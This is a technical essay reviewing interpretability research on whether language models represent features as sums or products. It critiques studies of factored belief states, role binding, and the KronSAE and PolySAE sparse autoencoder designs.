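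The edits were much less successful in two loops that included a process called "sns". In the first, edits to the two agents closed 74% and 90% of the gap. In the second, one edit closed 69% of the gap, and the other scored −41%, meaning it left the prediction farther from the target than no edit at all. A corrected edit, designed not to disturb the encoding of the other agent, raised that score only to 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation yet.

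The edits came after the last layer, so only a normalisation and the output step followed. The edits show that the output depends on the two beliefs in a separable way, but they don't show that the earlier layers compute with the beliefs separately.

The same paper proves that any process with two streams of outputs can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so such a description is no evidence that the data has natural parts. The description matters only if the parts are small enough to save dimensions. Several factorizations may do so, and the paper leaves open which one a transformer would learn.

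### Why a product dictionary would misdescribe these models

In these experiments, the activation is a sum with one contribution per process. For two processes with three hidden states each, let p₁, p₂, p₃ be the belief about the first and q₁, q₂, q₃ the belief about the second. A factored activation is then

x = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + q₃v₃

where the u vectors lie in one subspace and the v vectors in another.

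Suppose an analyst fits a dictionary whose latents are the nine products pᵢqⱼ, each with its own atom dᵢⱼ. If every atom is the sum uᵢ + vⱼ, the dictionary rebuilds x exactly, because the p's sum to one and so do the q's. But it uses nine latents where six would do, and with five such processes it would use 243 instead of 15. It also makes the network appear to keep a separate record for each pair of states, which it does not. The analyst cannot detect this from the perfect fit, so anyone who finds product latents should also apply the subtraction test to their atoms. If the atoms are sums, d₁₁ − d₂₁ equals d₁₂ − d₂₂ before any rescaling to length one.

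Multiplication still occurs in these models, but later. In the two-agent experiment, the probability of the next pair of outputs is a product of two terms, one for each agent. A transformer can produce this product by adding scores, because its final step, the softmax, exponentiates them, which turns sums of scores into products of probabilities. So a model can behave as if it multiplies factors without storing any products in its activations.

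### When a feature should stay whole

Each belief in these experiments takes up a plane, not a single direction. Splitting the plane into two separate features would be a mistake if its two coordinates only make sense together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a criterion for such cases. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

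- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- **Mixture:** a and b are never active together. A code with one coordinate for each breed of dog is an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. Days of the week arranged in a circle are close to irreducible. Knowing a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are far from independent, and rotating the circle does not make them independent.

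Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close a feature comes to being separable or a mixture. The first is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, which is zero for a separable feature. The second is the largest share of the activations that fits in a thin band across the cloud of points, which is high for a mixture. They applied both indices to 1,000 clusters of SAE atoms from GPT-2. The weekday cluster scored 0.95 bits on the first and 0.475 on the second, and it ranked ninth when they combined the two.

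They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, about what guessing would get, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this task.

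The criterion is more useful for identifying features that should not be split than for choosing how to split the others. Suppose a model places the four coloured shapes at the corners of a square, with colour on one axis and shape on the other, and all four are equally common. Colour and shape are independent, so the feature is separable into parts. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts red squares and blue circles on one axis, and red circles and blue squares on the other. No input is then active on both axes, so the feature is also a mixture of combinations. Small SAEs learned these same diagonals in the toy experiment with four features. Engels and colleagues point out that their definition is purely statistical and does not refer to interventions.

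Like the weekday circle, the beliefs about hidden states probably don't split into independent factors. The three probabilities sum to one, so a high value for one forces the others down. A dictionary made of single directions needs several atoms to cover the plane these probabilities lie on, and none of those atoms is the unit that the network represents.

### Binding words to roles

An additive code cannot record which colour belongs to which shape, or distinguish "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor". Smolensky's method solves this by summing outer products, each of which combines a filler, such as a word, with a role, such as subject or object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more flexible version in which a linear map converts the sum into an activation.

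Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this version to sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", specifying the three roles themselves. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three models that turn sentences into vectors and over 60% in three language models. They also used the fit to imitate activation patching, which copies an activation from one prompt into another to see how the output changes. Instead of copying an activation, they computed the change that swapping the subject should make. The effects correlated above 0.999 with those of real patching in all three language models.

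This is good evidence that the models encode who did what, but it is less clear that they do so with products. In the patching experiments, each word vector had 128 dimensions and each role vector had four. The sentences used only 77 occupations and five verbs. With so much room, the linear map can assign an unrelated vector to every pairing of a word with a role. The formula can then fit any activation of the form

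x = constant + subject vector + verb vector + object vector

which is additive. Binding by products makes a further claim, that "actor" as subject and "actor" as object are built from the same word vector. An exploratory test by Zhang and McCoy bears on this more directly. They left some word-role pairs out of the fitting data, and the fit still worked on those pairs, as it should if the roles share word vectors.

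They also used their fits to build SAEs with one latent for each word-role pair, and these explained 96% of the variance on average. So either products of words and roles or a flat list of pairs can describe the same activations.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in *A Bag of Concepts?*, using three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on. At the end of the sentence, the probes were right 97.5% to 98.9% of the time when training and testing used the same pair of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. A probe trained on other pairs did worse than chance at that position, at about 28%, which the researchers attribute to the test setup. At the word for the person, accuracy on new pairs was between 59% and 64%.

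The poor transfer is evidence against a single strong direction for "is the one acting" shared by all words, but not against binding. If a model binds words to roles by taking the outer product (⊗) of their vectors, swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the activation by (doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient), where each word stands for its vector. Swapping a teacher and a student changes it by a different vector, so there is no reason to expect a linear probe trained on one pair to work on the other. We would expect the same failure if the model instead used an additive code with an unrelated vector for each word-role pair.

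### From small models to language models

In the synthetic experiments, the researchers know the correct beliefs exactly, an advantage that no study of a language model can match. But these experiments also make factoring easy, because the processes are few and small, and in most of the experiments the tokens record every symbol the processes emit.

Text leaves out much of the world that produced it. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid the outputs of one of two agents, the correct beliefs about the agents became entangled, and covering 95% of their variance took about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In the trained transformers, the count rose from an average of 16 dimensions to 27 or 28, and it rose in all ten comparisons. At a threshold of 80%, there was no consistent difference. A language model is in a similar position when it reads one side of an argument, or a news report that omits half the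 causes. The best representation of what the text reveals about the world may not have separate parts, even if the world does.

Shai and colleagues still expect large models to represent factors separately, because a joint representation would not fit. Twenty factors with three states each would need almost 3.5 billion dimensions jointly and 40 separately, while the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, have 5,120. This is a strong argument against storing every combination in its own dimension, but a weaker one against storing some common combinations in superposition. Counting the dimensions that carry most of the variance, as both synthetic studies do, would not reveal such combinations. A language model could therefore represent most colours and shapes separately and still have a dedicated direction for "Starbucks".

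Researchers cannot apply the vary-one analysis directly to ordinary text, because they cannot change one hidden cause of a paragraph while holding the rest fixed. Sentence templates such as those of Zhang and McCoy allow a similar analysis by changing the subject while keeping the verb and object the same, but only for factors that a researcher has already thought of. Ehrlich and colleagues say the next step is to find such beliefs in networks where the correct answer is unknown, and they suggest sparse dictionaries as the natural tool.

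## What happens when every feature must be a pair?

The transformers trained on synthetic data stored their factors as sums. In KronSAE, the dictionary that Kurochkin and colleagues designed, every latent is a product of two parts, and none represents a part by itself.

### How a head makes pairs

KronSAE divides its latents into groups called heads and computes them in four steps:

1. In each head, the encoder computes m "base" pre-latents and n "extension" pre-latents. Each is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with negative values set to zero.
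2. It pairs every base p with every extension q and gives the pair the value √(pq). The result is zero unless both parts are positive, so it works like a logical AND.
3. With h heads, this produces F = hmn latents. TopK keeps the largest ones across all heads (50 in most of the experiments) and sets the rest to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent by its own atom and adds up the results.

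The square root keeps the latents on the same scale as the pre-latents. Doubling both parts doubles the pair, whereas a plain product would quadruple it.

The encoder needs h(m + n) projections for these latents. With four bases and four extensions per head, that is half as many as a flat encoder needs. With two of each, as for two colours and two shapes, both encoders need the same number, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2.

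Suppose a head has base pre-latents of 4 for red and 1 for blue, and extension pre-latents of 9 for square and 1 for circle. Its latents are then:

| | square (9) | circle (1) |
|---|---|---|
| red (4) | 6 | 2 |
| blue (1) | 3 | 1 |

The two diagonals have the same product, since 6 × 1 = 2 × 3. This is true for any pre-latents, because both products equal the square root of the product of all four pre-latents.

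### Two pairs bring in a third

An image of a red square and a blue circle contains two color-shape pairs with no part in common. A flat dictionary can describe it with two latents, one for each pair. In a KronSAE head, TopK cannot keep both of these latents without also keeping "red circle" or "blue square", unless all four are exactly tied. This is because multiplying the activations of "red square" and "blue circle" always gives the same result as multiplying those of "red circle" and "blue square", so the first two cannot both be stronger than the other two.

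The same is true of larger heads. The strongest latent combines the largest base with the largest extension. The second strongest replaces one of these with the second largest of its kind, so the top two always share a base or an extension.

If the model has a joint representation, the false pair causes a real error. The model represents the scene as (1, 0, 0, 1), in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle. If the head sets both true latents to 1, the product of the two false latents must also be 1, and TopK can remove at most one of them without removing a true one.

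Training can avoid this in two ways. It can put "red square" in one head and "blue circle" in another, which is easy with thousands of heads, but then the two pairs no longer draw on a shared set of colours and shapes. It can also rearrange the grid, because nothing requires a row to stand for a colour. If "red square" and "blue circle" share a row, the head can represent the scene correctly. The base for that row then means "red square or blue circle", and the false pairs appear in other scenes, such as a red square beside a blue square.

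The grid is this flexible because the product constrains which latents are active together, and how strongly, but not their atoms, which are the directions they add to the activation. "Red square" and "red circle" can have unrelated atoms, so KronSAE can fit either a joint or a factored representation. *Tensor-SAE*, a dictionary for images, instead constrains the decoder, where each atom is an outer product of a colour vector, a height vector and a width vector.

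KronSAE's atoms are related before training begins. Kurochkin and colleagues initialize each pair's atom as the sum of the encoder weights for its base and its extension, scaled to length one. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles, so two atoms that share a part start with a cosine of about 0.5, and two that share nothing start near 0. After training, atoms with the same head, base or extension form tight clusters, which the paper attributes to the architecture. Some of this clustering was present before training, so the clusters are weak evidence about the language model.

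### Reconstruction and absorption

Kurochkin and colleagues trained KronSAE on activations from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and compared it mainly with a flat TopK SAE. On Qwen, they trained both designs with the same amount of computation. With enough computation to train the flat SAE on 100 million tokens, KronSAE explained up to 4.3% more variance. Its advantage shrank to 0.8% at 500 million tokens and disappeared at a billion. KronSAE needs fewer operations per token, so it was trained on more text with the same computation, about twice as much with four bases and four extensions per head. Some of its early advantage may come from the extra data.

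On three smaller Pythia models, with SAEs trained on 125 million tokens, the flat SAE explained more variance than KronSAE in all six comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.011. KronSAE also depends on TopK. When JumpReLU replaced TopK, KronSAE explained 79.0% of the variance at an L0 of 32, and a flat JumpReLU SAE explained 81.3%.

Results for four KronSAE layouts, each trained with a budget of a billion tokens, give an idea of what the pairs contribute:

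| Latents | Bases × extensions | Heads | Encoder projections | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 4 × 8 | 1,024 | 12,288 | 0.822 |
| 32,768 | 2 × 4 | 4,096 | 24,576 | 0.834 |
| 65,536 | 4 × 8 | 2,048 | 24,576 | 0.835 |
| 65,536 | 2 × 4 | 8,192 | 49,152 | 0.844 |

The two middle rows have the same number of projections, but one has twice as many latents. The extra latents, all new pairings, improve reconstruction by only about 0.001. Doubling the projections while keeping the number of latents fixed improves it by 0.012 in the smaller dictionary and 0.009 in the larger. In these four runs, reconstruction depends much more on the number of projections than on the number of latents. Kurochkin and colleagues therefore advise users to keep m small and h large, which makes the grids small.

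KronSAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE. Absorption is a common fault of SAEs in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because a latent for lions covers that word. On Pythia-1.4B at an L0 of 16, the absorption score was 0.244 for KronSAE and 0.445 for the flat SAE. At an L0 of 32, the scores were 0.129 and 0.233, and at 128 and above they were nearly equal.

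The absorption score comes from the benchmark suite SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite and rejected two of its other metrics. The rest are noisier across random seeds and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than researchers assume. A near-halving of the absorption score may well be larger than this noise, but Kurochkin and colleagues report only one number per setting, with no measure of spread.

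They credit the improvement to the AND and the division into heads. On their account, a specific concept such as "elephant" stays in one head and cannot fully absorb "starts with E" in another. But the atom for "elephant" can include the "starts with E" direction whichever head it belongs to, which makes the "starts with E" latent redundant on that word. Another of their results also suggests that the grid does not cause the improvement. When they held the number of heads fixed, absorption fell as they reduced the number of bases, down to one. A head with one base has no grid, only a shared gate on all its extensions. It also saves no projections, since it needs n + 1 of them for n latents.

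### What an untrained dictionary already shows

Kurochkin and colleagues expected related features to end up in the same head. They tested this by measuring how strongly latents correlate on 5,000 texts, using heads with four bases and four extensions. On average, a latent correlated more strongly with others in its own head than with latents in other heads. An untrained KronSAE with random weights showed the same pattern more weakly.

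The untrained pattern follows from the algebra. Suppose each pre-latent is positive on half of all inputs, independently of the others. Each pair is then active on a quarter of inputs. Two pairs that share a base are both active when three pre-latents are positive, which happens on one input in eight, compared with one in sixteen if the pairs were independent. Their activity therefore has a correlation of 1/3. In a four-by-four head, six of the other 15 latents share a part with any given latent, so the average correlation within the head is 6/15 × 1/3, or about 0.13, before any training or TopK selection.

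The untrained value therefore measures what the design imposes, and only the increase during training can come from the data. That increase is evidence that the activations contain features worth grouping, but features can be correlated without being composed of shared parts. For instance, "doctor" and "hospital" often occur together, but neither is a variation on the other. Kurochkin and colleagues conclude only that their choice to impose correlations works as intended. They also note that the trained dictionary has correlated latents in different heads, so the heads capture only some of the groups.

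### A planted structure that suits the method

In another experiment, Kurochkin and colleagues chose the correlations themselves. They generated data with 256 features, each of them zero 87.5% of the time, and mixed the features so that they formed correlated blocks. A small network compressed the data, and the SAEs learned to rebuild the network's hidden states with 256 latents, four of them active at a time. The researchers then compared the covariance matrix C of the atoms with the planted covariance matrix S, using the RV coefficient:

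RV(S, C) = trace(SC) / √(trace(S²) × trace(C²))

The coefficient is 1 when the two matrices are identical. KronSAE scored 0.358, and the flat SAE scored 0.038, which is no better than chance.

This comparison is unfair to the flat SAE because the coefficient depends on the order of the latents. Suppose four features form two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with perfect correlation within each block and none between them. A dictionary with exactly the right atoms scores 1 if they are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but only 0.5 if they are in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. A flat SAE learns its atoms in an arbitrary order, while KronSAE's design puts related atoms next to each other.

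Matching the flat SAE's atoms to the network's features one by one raised its score to 0.080. In an appendix, Kurochkin and colleagues use a better matching method that accounts for whole groups, and average over eight planted structures. The flat SAE then scores 0.12 and KronSAE between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on the layout of its heads. But the planted structure consists of correlated blocks, which KronSAE's heads produce by design, and the data contains no pairs for a product to recover.

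The appendix also reports effective rank, roughly the number of directions a covariance matrix is spread over. The figures imply a value of about 15 for the planted structure. The network's own features have an effective rank of 63, the flat SAE's atoms 58.5, and KronSAE's atoms between 46 and 56. On this measure, the flat SAE is closer to the network, which is what the SAEs were describing, and KronSAE's atoms have a more compact structure than the features they are meant to represent. Kurochkin and colleagues nevertheless count the lower values in KronSAE's favour because they are closer to the data.

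### Pairs that are clearer than their parts

Kurochkin and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3 14B, write a description of each KronSAE latent from 16 examples and then use the description to predict which other texts activate it. The predictions were significantly better for pairs than for the pre-latents that make them up. If KronSAE combined simple concepts such as "red" into more complex ones such as "red square", its pre-latents should be at least as easy to interpret as its pairs.

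One base in the Qwen dictionary suggests why. Its examples mix the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual matters. It responds to "-like" when combined with one extension, to spirituality with a second, and to directions with a third. Kurochkin and colleagues describe the base as carrying several meanings and the extension as selecting one of them. They expect such mixed parts because the encoder has fewer projections than latents.

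Similarly, a computer keyboard can use fewer wires by identifying each key with one row wire and one column wire, neither of which has a meaning of its own.

A fourth extension responds to names and abbreviations, and its pair with the same base responds to medical terms for steroids and hormones. The paper treats this as a new meaning, not a simple intersection of the two parts. But a pair can be active only on inputs that activate both of its parts, so the steroid terms must activate both, and the descriptions of those parts must be incomplete. The descriptions are also poor evidence of composition, because compositional explanations are easy to invent afterwards. For example, one could point out that the "-oid" in "steroid" is itself a suffix meaning "like". Efficient coding is a simpler explanation. The encoder needed some pair of a base and an extension to identify steroid terms, and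 this one was available.

Other heads give mixed results. In one, a base for the number three and an extension for geographic terms combine into a feature for place names. The same extension combines with a base for digits and proper nouns into a feature for the state of Illinois. Illinois is both a proper noun and a place, but that description fits every other state too, so the parts don't explain why the pair picks out Illinois. Another head behaves more like composition. There, a base for names of institutions and an extension for maps and institutions together pick out names containing "Institute". Kurochkin and colleagues say that AND-like behaviour is very common, but that a pair often resembles only one of its parts. They leave a finer analysis to later work.

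Pairs might also get better scores just because they are narrower. If two independent parts are each active on 10% of tokens, their pair is active on 1%. Latents that are active less often, or on a smaller variety of words, tended to get higher interpretability scores in the same study. A useful control would pair pre-latents from different heads at random and score the results. If these pairs also scored higher than their parts, composition would not explain the difference.

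### A useful assumption, untested as an account of the model

KronSAE is reasonable engineering. It is based on the assumption that related features tend to occur together and can share encoder weights. This assumption saves computation and helps most when the training budget is small, as a good assumption should. Kurochkin and colleagues expect KronSAE to fall behind flat SAEs at large budgets because it has fewer weights to train. Reconstruction would have suffered more if the assumption had fit the activations badly, so the results are some evidence that features in language models come in correlated groups. Comparing KronSAE with an encoder that saves the same number of weights in another way would help show how much the products matter.

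The KronSAE paper does not test whether the language models use these pairs. Neither the main text nor the nine appendices report an experiment that changes a latent and measures the effect on the model's output, or one that runs the model on KronSAE's reconstructions. The paper suggests that the clusters of atoms may be useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, but does not test this.

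A researcher could start with the mixed base, removing its pairs from the activation one at a time, on texts where each is active, and comparing the effects on the model's predictions. If the model uses the base as a unit, these effects should have more in common than the effects of removing pairs with different bases. If the base is only part of an address, the effect of removing the steroid pair should be no more similar to the effect of removing the compass-direction pair than to that of removing any other latent.

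## What happens when interactions between features are optional?

KronSAE can only represent a feature as a pair. PolySAE (Koromilas et al., ICML 2026) keeps ordinary latents and lets the decoder add a correction when several of them are active together. If a model's activations contain no interactions, training could in principle set these corrections to zero, leaving an ordinary SAE.

### Squares and cubes in the decoder

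An ordinary SAE encoder produces a list of latents z, and the decoder computes

x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

Here y₁ is the ordinary sum of atoms, y₂ comes from pairs of latents, y₃ comes from triples, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers. With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own atom. PolySAE instead builds every term from the same weighted sums of latents. On GPT-2 Small it works as follows:

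1. It multiplies z by a matrix U to get 768 weighted sums.
2. A matrix C₁ turns these sums into y₁.
3. It squares the first 64 sums, and a matrix C₂ turns the squares into y₂.
4. It cubes the same 64 sums, and a matrix C₃ turns the cubes into y₃.

The columns of U are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to each other. Training restores this property after every step.

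Squaring a sum produces products. Suppose one of the sums has a weight of 0.6 on a latent s for "star" and 0.8 on a latent c for "coffee":

(0.6s + 0.8c)² = 0.36s² + 0.64c² + 0.96sc

Only the last term is an interaction. When both latents equal 1, it contributes 0.96 of the total 1.96, and the rest comes from each latent acting alone. A text about coffee that doesn't mention stars is therefore also pushed in the "Starbucks" direction. The decoder can remove the unwanted squared terms with a second sum, because (s + c)² − (s − c)² = 4sc, but the design doesn't require this.

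The directions for all pairs form a three-way array, with two axes for latents and one for the dimensions of the activation. PolySAE writes this array as a CP decomposition with 64 components. Whether another set of components would fit equally well depends on the loadings, but orthonormal columns at least stop the components from growing very large and cancelling each other out. The directions for different pairs are not independent, because the 64 numbers that determine how "star" combines with "coffee" also determine how "star" combines with every other latent.

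### Did the data ask for interactions?

Training starts with λ₂ at −0.5 and λ₃ at 0.5, and no penalty pushes either towards zero. The paper does not report their final values, but these would mean little by themselves because halving λ₂ and doubling C₂ leaves the decoder unchanged. Finding out whether the activations require interactions means comparing fits with and without them.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity: TopK, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one). PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three, all with Matryoshka. The differences are small. On Gemma-2-2B with TopK, for example, the error was 1.59 for the ordinary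 SAE and 1.65 for PolySAE.

The paper fairly calls this comparable. But PolySAE can represent everything an ordinary SAE can, so its best possible fit to the training data cannot be worse. Where the error went up, training probably did not reach that fit. These results give no sign that rebuilding the activations accurately requires products.

Another experiment suggests that training often misses the best fit. Koromilas and colleagues varied the number of squared and cubed sums on GPT-2 Small from 64 to 768 each. A decoder with more sums can match one with fewer, so the error would never rise as sums are added if training found the best fit. The error ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, and the smallest decoder was among the best. The researchers conclude that 64 sums are enough to capture the interactions. But they didn't test zero sums, and the ordinary TopK SAE, which has none, had a lower error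 of 0.52 on the same model.

The missing comparison matters because PolySAE also changes the additive part of the decoder. It builds its atoms from C₁ and U, whereas an ordinary SAE learns each atom freely. PolySAE can still produce any set of atoms, but training may arrive at a different set than it would in an ordinary SAE. On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has about 688,000 (3%) more parameters than an ordinary SAE, and six-sevenths of the extra parameters are in C₁. The right control is a PolySAE with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero, which none of the paper's ablations includes. Without it, any advantage of PolySAE could come from the changed additive part.

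### Better latents, for uncertain reasons

PolySAE's clearest advantage is in probing. For each yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it is in German, the researchers chose the latent whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained a classifier on that latent alone. PolySAE had a higher mean F1 in all twelve comparisons, by about 8 points on average, and a higher F1 in 65 of the 72 individual results.

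The table averages over the three kinds of sparsity. The scores for five latents are the one-latent scores plus the average gains the paper reports for going from one latent to five.

| Language model | One latent, SAE | One latent, PolySAE | Five latents, SAE | Five latents, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
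| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models, the advantage almost disappears with five latents. The ordinary SAE on Gemma has nearly the same information but spreads it over more latents. The advantage remains on the two Pythia models.

Noise is unlikely to explain results this consistent. In his audit of the benchmark, Chanin estimated that two single runs of this kind of probe must differ by about 3.5 points of accuracy for the difference to be reliable. PolySAE's gains are in F1, a different measure, but most of its average gains are well above 3.5 points. The exception is Gemma-2-2B with TopK, where the average gain was 0.7.

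It is less clear that the interactions cause the improvement, because the classifier uses only the latents and the products exist only in the decoder. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products account for the effects of context, so each latent can represent one meaning. PolySAE's advantage grows as more latents are active at once, which supports this explanation because there are then more pairs to model (4 active latents form 6 pairs, and 128 form 8,128).

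The gains are largest, however, on identifying the language of a text, where they average about 16 points, compared with 7 on the other five tasks. Products might help by keeping the dictionary from splitting "German" into separate features for German nouns, German verbs and so on. But other changes that discourage splitting could help just as much. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which have no interaction terms, had the best probing scores despite poor reconstruction.

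*SynthSAEBench* also reports that Matryoshka SAEs show the same pattern on real language models. In the PolySAE experiments, by contrast, the ordinary Matryoshka SAE had the lowest or joint-lowest mean F1 on every model, so the baselines may have been weaker than they could have been. If the tasks have equal numbers of yes and no cases, a classifier that always predicts yes has an F1 of 66.7, which is about what single latents from the ordinary SAEs score.

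Better probing is also weak evidence that PolySAE's decoder describes the model correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that single-latent probes on Gemma-2-2B were as accurate with an SAE whose atoms were fixed at random directions as with a fully trained SAE (both 0.70, using BatchTopK at an L0 of 225).

The paper's second measure of quality is the Wasserstein distance between the activations of the two classes, which is the average distance the values of one class would have to move to match those of the other. It was roughly two to ten times larger for PolySAE. But the distance depends on the scale of the latents. If a dictionary's atoms are half as long, its latents must be twice as large to rebuild the same activation, so the distance doubles even though the classes' overlap is unchanged. The comparison is informative only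 if both dictionaries' latents are on the same scale.

### What a correlation of 0.06 means

Koromilas and colleagues argue that the interactions capture composition rather than just which features tend to occur together. To test this, they measured the strength of each pair's interaction as the length of its decoder direction times λ₂, and counted how often both latents were active on the same token in a million texts. The correlation between strength and count was only 0.06. The ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance of the two latents instead, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the count.

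The covariance is calculated from activations and the interaction strength from weights alone, so they measure different things. The covariance is large mainly when two latents are often active together, which nearly guarantees a high correlation with co-occurrence. A fairer comparison would use the same quantity for both dictionaries, such as the covariance of PolySAE's own latents.

We would also expect a correlation near zero from a decoder with random weights, which contain no information about the texts. So the correlation of 0.06 counts against the idea that the weights merely copy co-occurrence, but it is not evidence that they encode composition.

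The paper highlights pairs of latents that interact strongly but rarely occur together. The data provide the least evidence about these pairs. If two latents are never active on the same token, their interaction doesn't affect the reconstruction error, and its strength is a by-product of how each latent combines with others. That strength could still correctly predict how the two interact, but the prediction would need checking on new texts where they do occur together.

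### Starbucks and its rivals

In the paper's main example, latents for "star, stars" and "coffee, tea" are both active on "Starbucks" in a passage about beer brewed with espresso. The ordinary SAE's latent for the same word responds to "Apple" and "Google". Koromilas and colleagues count the ordinary latent's response as a failure to represent the composed meaning, but it is arguably the better description, because Starbucks is a well-known company and "star" matches only the spelling of its name.

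A product also can't distinguish a true composition from a coincidence, because the decoder receives only the latents. If "star" and "coffee" were as active on a word in a sentence about a film star's coffee as they are on "Starbucks", the decoder would add the same "Starbucks" correction. So the correction doesn't show that the language model built one concept out of two.

Some of the other examples are more natural. Latents for "train, rail" and "diet, fitness" are both active on the phrase "weight train", where the second could help select the right sense of "train". Others are hard to read as compositions. One pairs "bound, ice" with "gun, guns" in a sentence about gun owners in Texas, and the paper lists it as an example of word formation.

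To go beyond selected examples, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction strength. For each pair, they gave the model the words that most activate the two latents and some sentences in which both were active. The model scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how well it matched "the composite concept implied by features i and j". About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9.

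The experiment has no baseline for interpreting this figure. A sentence that activates both "coffee" and "London" is likely to be about coffee in London, so it should score well whether or not the decoder has learned an interaction. The instructions also presuppose that each pair implies a composite concept. A better design would include pairs whose features occur together equally often but interact weakly, and test whether strongly interacting pairs score higher.

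### Steering with a sum

The conference version of the paper also includes an experiment that steers the language model. For each of 27 compound concepts, the researchers added the atoms of the two latents involved to the activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small while it continued a text. They used 12 prompts per concept, for a total of 324 trials in each of three conditions: PolySAE's atoms, the ordinary SAE's atoms and no steering. They report that PolySAE improved the rank of the target by 41.5 places on average.

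In one example, the model had to name a controversial cross-border project. Without steering, it named the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. When steered with PolySAE's atoms for "Canada" and "oil", it named the intended target, the Keystone XL pipeline.

The vector they added was dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two individual PolySAE atoms, with no product term. The experiment therefore shows that these atoms are useful for steering, but not whether PolySAE's interactions are right. If anything, the success of a plain sum suggests that GPT-2 can combine "Canada" with "oil" in its later layers, without a separate direction for the combination at layer 8. On the same prompt, the ordinary SAE's atoms similarly led the model to name Trans Mountain, another Canadian oil pipeline.

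The comparison between the two dictionaries may also be uneven. The pairs shown all come from PolySAE's lists of interesting interactions, and an ordinary SAE may not have a good counterpart for each latent. The paper also judges some successes generously. For "dragon" and "steel", with the target "Iron", it counts a change from "Mage" to "Grim Reaper" as meaningful.

The length of the added vector matters too. Two atoms of length one add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), adding three philosophy-related features together put philosophical words into 32 of 36 outputs, while adding one of them with the same coefficient did so in none of 45. Doubling the single feature's coefficient, to make the vectors similar in length, raised its count to 25 of 45. The combination still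 did better, but most of the original gap was due to its longer vector.

### Testing the product itself

PolySAE's results support only the claim that training with this decoder produces latents that match labelled categories better, with little or no loss in reconstruction quality, and atoms that can steer GPT-2 Small. It is still unclear whether the interactions cause these results or whether language models contain anything that corresponds to them.

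In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) offer a template for a better test. They examined whether the effects of features from ordinary SAEs on a model's behaviour are additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed the contributions of random subsets from the activation and left the rest of it unchanged. After each removal, they measured the model's response, such as how strongly it preferred the correct pronoun. They then fitted two formulas to the results from 256 subsets and tested them on 128 others. The first gives each latent a fixed effect, and the second adds a term for each of the 120 pairs.

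Pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of three language models and six behaviours. On average, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse predictions, so the improvement does not come merely from having more parameters. The PolySAE experiments lack this kind of control.

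Ma and colleagues also repeated the test with random rotations of the 16 contributions, which span the same subspace and have the same total. Effects were more additive with the SAE's directions in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the SAE's directions and 12% with the rotated ones.

These interactions arise in a model's later layers, because the SAEs only add features together, and they can be large. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 features on a set of exam questions, the rank correlation was only 0.59 using individual effects and 0.78 using pairs. As in the two-agent transformers, features can jointly affect the output without being multiplied together in the activation.

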